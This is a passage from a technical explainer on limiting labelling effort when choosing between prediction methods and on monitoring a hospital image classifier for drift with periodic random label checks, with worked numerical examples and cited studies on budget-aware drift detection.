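The user need not spend the whole budget. Zhang and colleagues stop labelling when no possible outcome of the remaining labels could change the choice, or when the possible improvement is worth less than another label. If one candidate leads another by an estimated $d$, and the uncertainty about that lead has standard deviation $s$, even perfect knowledge would improve the expected result by at most

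$$\frac{\sqrt{d^2+s^2}-d}{2}.$$

If one candidate leads by 0.04 in Brier score, with an uncertainty of 0.03, the limit is 0.005, so further comparison is hardly worth a biopsy. In tests on corrupted CIFAR images, where the candidates were prediction methods, this approach used 91% to 95% fewer labels than labeling a fixed number per batch, with similar accuracy.

### Labelling again as the domain changes

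A hospital replaces scanners and admits different patients over time, so a correction that passed its check can become outdated. Li and colleagues suggest repeating the calibration from time to time, but do not say how often.

Labeling a few random cases each month can reveal large changes in accuracy. Suppose the accuracy of accepted predictions was 0.9, and the hospital checks a random 25 of them each month. It raises an alarm if at least 11 of the last 50 were wrong. If accuracy hasn't changed, a given set of 50 has a 0.9% chance of triggering a false alarm. If accuracy has fallen to 0.7, the chance of an alarm is 92%, but collecting the 50 labels takes two months. If accuracy has fallen only to 0.85, the chance is 12%.

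Automatic drift detectors face the same limit. *Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget* (2021) warns that with few labels, detectors that rely on observed errors may never trigger, or may trigger at random.

Unlabelled data can help in deciding when to collect more labels. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) studied a classifier that recognises household devices from their network traffic. Its method sets the number of labels in each period in proportion to the drift detected in the unlabelled traffic. This reduced labelling from 0.1% of the traffic to 0.083%, while the F1-score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.897 to 0.893. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) describes two related systems. MLDemon combines signals from the inputs with labels on demand, and Drift2Act sets the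 size of each label check based on evidence of drift.

The hospital should keep a minimum rate of random checks even when its images seem unchanged, because a new diagnostic criterion cannot be detected from unlabelled images. It should also recheck whenever it knows that labelling practice has changed.

The old labels still have some value after an alarm. The hospital can use its current corrected confidence as the prior and update it with fresh labels. If accuracy has dropped a lot, the old correction should carry only as much weight as a few labels.
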